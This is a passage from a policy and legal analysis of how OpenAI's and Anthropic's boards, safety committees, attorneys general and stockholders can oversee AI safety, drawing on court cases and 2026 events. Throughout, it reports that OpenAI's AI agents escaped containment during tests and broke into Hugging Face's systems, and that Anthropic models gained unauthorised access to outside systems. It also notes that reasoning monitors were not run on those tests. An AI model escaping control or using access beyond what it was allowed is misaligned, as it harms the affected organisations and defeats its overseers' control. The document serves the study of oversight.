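The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names both the Foundation and the company as defendants, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the attack first.

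OpenAI has not said when the SSC first heard about the problem. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new controls. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents. But if the people running the July response did not understand what the team had seen in May, part-time directors probably did not either.

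It would be unfair to expect directors to follow every unusual event in a company that runs thousands of experiments. Even a well-briefed committee might have read in June that staff saw no need to stop the test, and done nothing further. The committee needed a rule for which events must be reported to it, regardless of how staff judged them.

The SSC's best-known power, to delay launches, would not have helped because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but if the committee does most of its work just before launches, it may never review a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

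### The November 2026 safety rules

After the incident, OpenAI tightened its rules, which it set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can. Employees can flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). EconoTimes mentions no role for the SSC in either process.

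The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, so if an engineer thinks the public should hear about an escaped agent and her managers disagree, other managers decide. Letting her appeal to the SSC would take very little effort.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also gives the SSC a fairly distant role, in which it only "provides oversight" of company leaders' decisions about safeguards. In September, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework since the restructuring. The framework therefore left out the committee's power to halt a release, which the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

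The new reviews also start too late to catch everything, because the prototype behind the July incident never left the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company can continue any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by reward. If those documents went to the SSC, its members could learn about a dangerous model long before anyone proposed a launch.

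### What must Anthropic tell its trustees?

Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, so they lack the easy access to information that OpenAI's shared directors have. They can ask the company for information, but it may refuse some requests. loops describes advance notices for steps such as transferring a model, but lists none for events like an accident during testing.

A right to request information is useful only to someone who knows what to ask about. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Not For Private Gain attributes this to a mistake involving an outside vendor and considers it less serious than OpenAI's incident. A trustee who had not heard about the Anthropic incident would have had no reason to request the file.

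The trust gets better information from its power to approve some risk reports, since managers must show trustees a report to get it approved. But the same managers oversee the writing of the reports, which cover the dangers they already know about.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. The trust chose both men, so they could link the trustees to the company, although they too depend on what staff tell them. With only two members on the committee, either can block action.

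### What would help, and what it would cost

The SSC's most obvious need is its own staff. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1 percent of the $1 billion the Foundation said in March it would spend over the next year. They could attend safety meetings, read incident logs and brief the directors without going through Altman. A bigger problem than the money is that hiring ten good evaluators could take them away from testing models. Managers might also speak less freely with a committee analyst in the room. The Foundation should employ the specialists itself, because if the company did, their promotions would depend on the people they reported on.

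The Foundation also needs its own lawyers, if it does not already have them. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". That phrase determines when directors must consider only the mission, and what the SSC may block. A lawyer who advises both the company and the charity can't argue for the charity's reading against the company's. Resolving a disagreement through separate lawyers could take a week instead of a short phone call, so the Foundation and the company should agree on the meaning before an emergency.

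Internal auditors normally check whether staff follow a company's financial controls, and they could check safety controls too. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An auditor could have found that gap without knowing much about AI, by comparing a list of the tests under way with a list of those being monitored. Auditors are less likely to catch dangers that no rule covers yet, and staff may learn to satisfy the checklist without reducing the risks.

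Direct access to outside evaluators would help with those unfamiliar dangers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report. In November OpenAI began placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. The SSC should meet these assessors without managers present, as audit committees do with outside auditors. However, the assessors need OpenAI's goodwill to keep working there, which may make them less critical, and every extra person with access to a dangerous model is a security risk.

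Employees often know about a problem first, as the team that saw the agents in May did. Boeing's settlement with its stockholders created an ombudsperson for some employees' concerns, and an AI company could let employees go straight to the SSC and forbid managers to punish them for it. Many of the reported problems would turn out to be harmless. If employees filed 60 reports a year and each took 20 hours to check, the total would be 1,200 hours. Part-time directors could not do that work themselves, so protected reporting depends on the committee having its own staff.

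It also depends on employees realising that what they have seen is important, so some reports should be automatic. Under OpenAI's revised procedures, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI could send the same alerts to Kolter, and Anthropic could send its own to its trustees. Kolter and the trustees would get some false alarms at night, but they would no longer have to wait for someone to decide that they needed to know.

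## Who can make such a board answer?

Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity appears on its website, OpenAI's in its charter and Anthropic's in its certificate of incorporation (Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). A court can enforce a certificate of incorporation, while a promise on a website has little legal force unless it misleads customers. OpenAI's charter is somewhere in between, because the company agreed with the attorneys general in 2025 to adopt it as its principles.

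Enforcing even a binding promise requires someone with the right to sue over it and a reason to do so. Nobody outside a self-perpetuating board can vote its members out, so the people who can sue matter more than they would at an ordinary company.

### Attorneys general and the Hershey Trust

An attorney general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to block a transaction, recover money or remove directors. To win at trial, the attorney general usually has to prove that the directors broke their duty of care or loyalty, and judges defer heavily to directors' decisions. State charity offices are also small relative to the number of charities they oversee, so they seldom intervene over how a board interprets its mission.

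The Hershey Trust is the best-known exception. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, created the trust in 1909 to pay for a school for orphans. By 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the votes at Hershey Foods and had around half of its wealth in the company's shares. Its board, which chose its own members, decided to look for a buyer for the company to spread the school's money across other investments. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and protested.

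Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale. In early September, about six weeks after the plan became public, a judge issued an injunction blocking the sale until a trial. The board then voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company. Most of its members left within months in a reorganisation that Fisher's office had pressed for, and the state passed a law that made it harder for the trust to sell control.

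Fisher acted before any harm occurred and did not have to prove that anyone had stolen or lied. He protected a town that wanted to keep its main employer, but it is far from clear that he was defending the trust's purpose. The school's pupils might well have been better off with more varied investments, and Fisher was running for governor at the time.

Local interests influenced the OpenAI settlement too. California's first condition keeps the headquarters of both the Foundation and the company in the state. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, mentioned that commitment alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

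The sale of a company is also unusually easy to stop, because it takes months and needs a buyer. The agreements with OpenAI are meant to guarantee a similar warning. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice, half the time Fisher had, before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its own power over the board. The notice rule does not cover the release of a model, which the public may not hear about until the day it happens.

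### Has OpenAI kept its 2025 agreements?

Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in September 2026 and judged each one on public evidence.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors who sit on both boards |
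| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety questions; giving the Foundation enough staff; having a majority of independent directors |
| Too early to tell | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the first annual report |

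Paul Christiano's appointment soon afterwards settled one of the last two, which leaves six commitments that outsiders can confirm. Most of the rest depend on facts OpenAI keeps private. For example, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has not published the contract, so the campaigners could only presume the right still exists.

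The three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts are weaker than they sound. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions, and the campaigners' main reason for doubting that this works is the break-in at Hugging Face. A bad accident is some evidence of bad priorities, but directors who cared only about the mission could also have missed the warning signs. The verdict on independence concerns directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI, and the agreements let the company's board decide whether those directors count as independent.

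The company must also publish a report at least once a year that shows progress toward its mission. Delaware law alone would require a report only every two years, and only to stockholders. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and none had appeared by early September. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain how OpenAI defines "safety and security", when the SSC had used its powers, and what anyone told the committee before the Hugging Face break-in.

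A missed deadline would be easy to spot, but a vague report would be much harder to act on because OpenAI is required only to provide evidence of progress. The Fletcher School notes that a public benefit corporation's board generally decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

The attorneys general had the most influence before they let the restructuring go ahead. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School. A judge would be very reluctant to unwind the deal now, so an attorney general who found a breach would probably ask for an order to fix it. The agreements help with the attorneys general's shortage of staff by letting them hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

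### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. His complaint uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. Because he did not rely on charity law, he has to prove that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, but not that any director broke a duty.

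Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

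Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the conduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled Californians instead, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Any money the Foundation paid would come from funds meant for charity.

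The court order could matter more than the penalty because it would apply to future tests. But winning the order may take years, and OpenAI could release many models in the meantime. The complaint names eight of Bonta's lawyers besides Bonta himself, a large team for a state to commit to one company.

Other officials have also used consumer law and general investigative powers. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). After the break-in, 15 states demanded answers (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents from both OpenAI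 and Anthropic.

Consumer law applies to Anthropic, which has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise. But these officials are examining how the companies behave, not whether the people who appoint the directors have done their jobs.

### Who can sue a charity?

Private citizens can seldom sue a charity's board, because courts usually find that they lack standing. The directors themselves may have the best chance. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a few trustees of a California college objected when the majority planned to turn it into a conventional medical school. California's Supreme Court let them sue, partly because an attorney general may not know enough about what happens inside a charity.

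Christiano or Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, might be able to bring a case like that, and they would have access to documents no outsider can see. But the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so they could not be sure the California rule would apply. The other members of a self-perpetuating board could also decline to re-elect a director who sued, which makes this right much less useful than it looks.

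Donors occasionally get into court. Elon Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation towards profit, and a judge let his claims go to trial, which is further than most donors get. She dismissed them in May 2026, apparently because he had sued too late. If so, the outcome does not settle whether OpenAI stayed true to its purpose.

The trial still made public the SSC's two formal requests for a delay, and court documents described Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

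### Directors who never ask about safety

Stockholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The leading recent case concerns Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it had sold, closed its factories and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then had to accept a rescue investment that left existing stockholders with a smaller share.

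A stockholder named Jack Marchand sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and food safety is among the most central risks for a company that makes only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

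Before a stockholder can sue on a company's behalf, she normally has to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The Blue Bell case depended partly on one director, a retired finance chief. The court doubted that he could judge the chief executive impartially, because he owed his career to the family that ran the company and the family had helped get a college building named after him. Directors who recruit people they know may therefore make such a suit slightly easier to bring.

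Stockholders still lose most of these cases because they must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. Boeing's directors settled after a judge applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX crashes. Stockholders in both cases relied on internal board records, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that stockholders can usually demand.

Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stronger defense in court than Blue Bell's did, because under *Marchand* a board with no reporting system is easier to hold liable than a board with a bad one. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, but the company's directors could probably point to it. A stockholder would then have to prove that directors knew about a danger and ignored it. At OpenAI, the warning signs of May and June 2026 seem to have stopped with the staff, so the directors may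 not have known about them.

These suits also recover only what the company lost. If an AI model helped criminals steal $1 billion from strangers but the developer's profits didn't suffer, its stockholders would have almost nothing to sue over. If a state then fined the developer $500 million, they could sue over the fine. Bonta's lawsuit could therefore lead to private ones, because stockholders might blame the directors for any penalty the company paid.

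### Suing over the public benefit

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sue over how its directors balanced profit against the public benefit, even if the company lost no money. To do so, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Anthropic's listing in November made this threshold much easier to meet. Two percent of its roughly 17 billion shares is about 340 million, more than any of its founders owns, but an engineer with $2 million in shares can now sue over the balance alone. So could a charity that bought the stock for that purpose. At OpenAI, which is still private, the OpenAI Foundation and the largest investors are the most likely to qualify. The Foundation would have little need to sue, since it can replace the directors.

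Winning would be much harder. Under Delaware law, a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway would almost certainly meet that standard. The default rules also make it very difficult to get money from the directors, so a successful plaintiff would probably get a court order instead. Such suits have been very rare since Delaware created the PBC in 2013.

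OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, because they must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general, who negotiated this duty, are best able to enforce it, since stockholders have little reason to complain when a board gives their financial interests too much weight.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

Only Anthropic and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley and colleagues (2023) described the required stake as a share of the company's equity, not of its votes, but did not say how large it must be or how long the stockholders must have held it. If equity is still the test, Amazon and Google might be able to sue the trustees even though their main class of stock has no vote. The seven founders, who together own about a tenth of the company, might also qualify.

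The company is an odd choice of enforcer because its directors would have to decide whether to sue the trustees, who elect most of the board. Managers could press for a suit, but they would be most likely to do so if the trustees were blocking something the managers wanted.

A court could presumably order trustees to follow the agreement, or remove one who refused. Nobody appears to have tried.

Anthropic could have set up a charitable trust, which an attorney general could have enforced. The trust's present purpose might have ruled that out, because it includes stockholders' financial interests and a charity can't exist partly to enrich investors. Anthropic could still give an outsider the right to enforce the agreement. A university or a former judge with no stake in the company would at least have no financial reason to stay quiet.

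### What the companies have to publish

Enforcement usually starts when somebody notices a problem, so the companies' disclosure duties matter. Since listing its shares, Anthropic has had to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A buyer in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood and the shares then fell. The buyer does not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and American investors often bring such suits.

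Securities law protects investors' money, however, and companies write their filings with that in mind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right and an accident lowered the share price, people who bought shares might have a claim. People hurt by the accident could not use the same law unless they also owned shares.

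Careful wording can protect a company too, because a statement of intention is hard to call false. Anthropic wrote that the trust "is intended to operate" as an independent body with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in office had worked in AI safety.

American charities must make public their annual tax return, Form 990, which covers their mission, directors and dealings with insiders. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim discovered from OpenAI's return that the company had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. But OpenAI's return for 2024 came out only in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). On the same schedule, the return covering the Hugging Face break-in would appear in late 2027. Anthropic's trust files no comparable return.

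California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, addresses safety more directly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 did not cover the July break-in, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Under the law, the loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

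SB 53 also leaves companies to write the standards the state will hold them to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models that only employees use, while the new one mostly covers models released outside the company. Under the new one, OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests. Breaking the new framework can bring a penalty under SB 53, so a company has a reason to promise less in it.

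Even so, a narrow promise in writing gives outsiders something to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can see whether a document is missing, but it is much harder to find out whether the company did the work behind it.

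### Why theft is easier to catch than neglect

On Form 990, each charity must report whether it discovered a significant diversion of its assets during the year, which for a large charity means more than $250,000. There is no similar question about whether a charity neglected its mission, and one would be difficult to write. If a treasurer steals $300,000, the bank balance no longer matches the accounts, so an auditor who has never met the treasurer can find the gap and prove it in court. A safety committee that skims a report leaves no wrong figure for an auditor to find.

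Conflicts of interest also leave records. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally hold shares. It also reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings. OpenAI may have handled these conflicts properly, but investigators at least know which contracts to ask for.

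Neglect often has no visible result either. Suppose a careful board keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent a year, and a careless one lets it rise to 4 percent. Over five years, the careful board has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a serious accident, and the careless one still has an 82 percent chance. A court that acted only after an accident would miss most careless boards and would sometimes blame a careful one that was unlucky.

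Counting near misses would help, because they happen far more often than disasters. But if Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of its incidents, and it took a state investigation to learn that there were more. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell, because the company decides what counts as an incident worth disclosing.

An attorney general could more easily prove that a board skipped a required step than that it showed bad judgment. If the law required a safety committee to meet before each major training run, record who dissented and receive every serious alert, an attorney general could check the minutes. Boards could still follow these steps without taking them seriously. But judges let the Blue Bell case proceed because the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the theft question on Form 990 works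 because charities have to report a fact.

### Who can act, and when?

| Who | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, over the OpenAI Foundation | Yes, with 21 days' notice of some changes but none of a release | Yes, including asking a court to remove directors |
| California's attorney general, over large AI developers | Partly, by enforcing SB 53's rules on publishing and following a framework | Yes, under unfair competition and nuisance law |
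| Dissenting directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Perhaps, if a court accepts their right to sue | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| Donors to OpenAI | Rarely | Rarely |
| Stockholders of OpenAI or Anthropic | Only with enough shares, and only over how directors balanced profit and the public benefit | Yes, if the company lost money and its directors acted in bad faith |
| Buyers in Anthropic's share offering | Not at all | Yes, if the registration document misled them and the shares fell |
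| Anthropic and its larger stockholders, over the trustees | Yes, though they have little reason to sue for more caution | Yes, with the same weakness |
| An attorney general using charity law, over Anthropic's trustees | Not at all | Not at all |
| Members of the public, over either company's directors | Not at all | Not at all, though they can sue the company for their own injuries |
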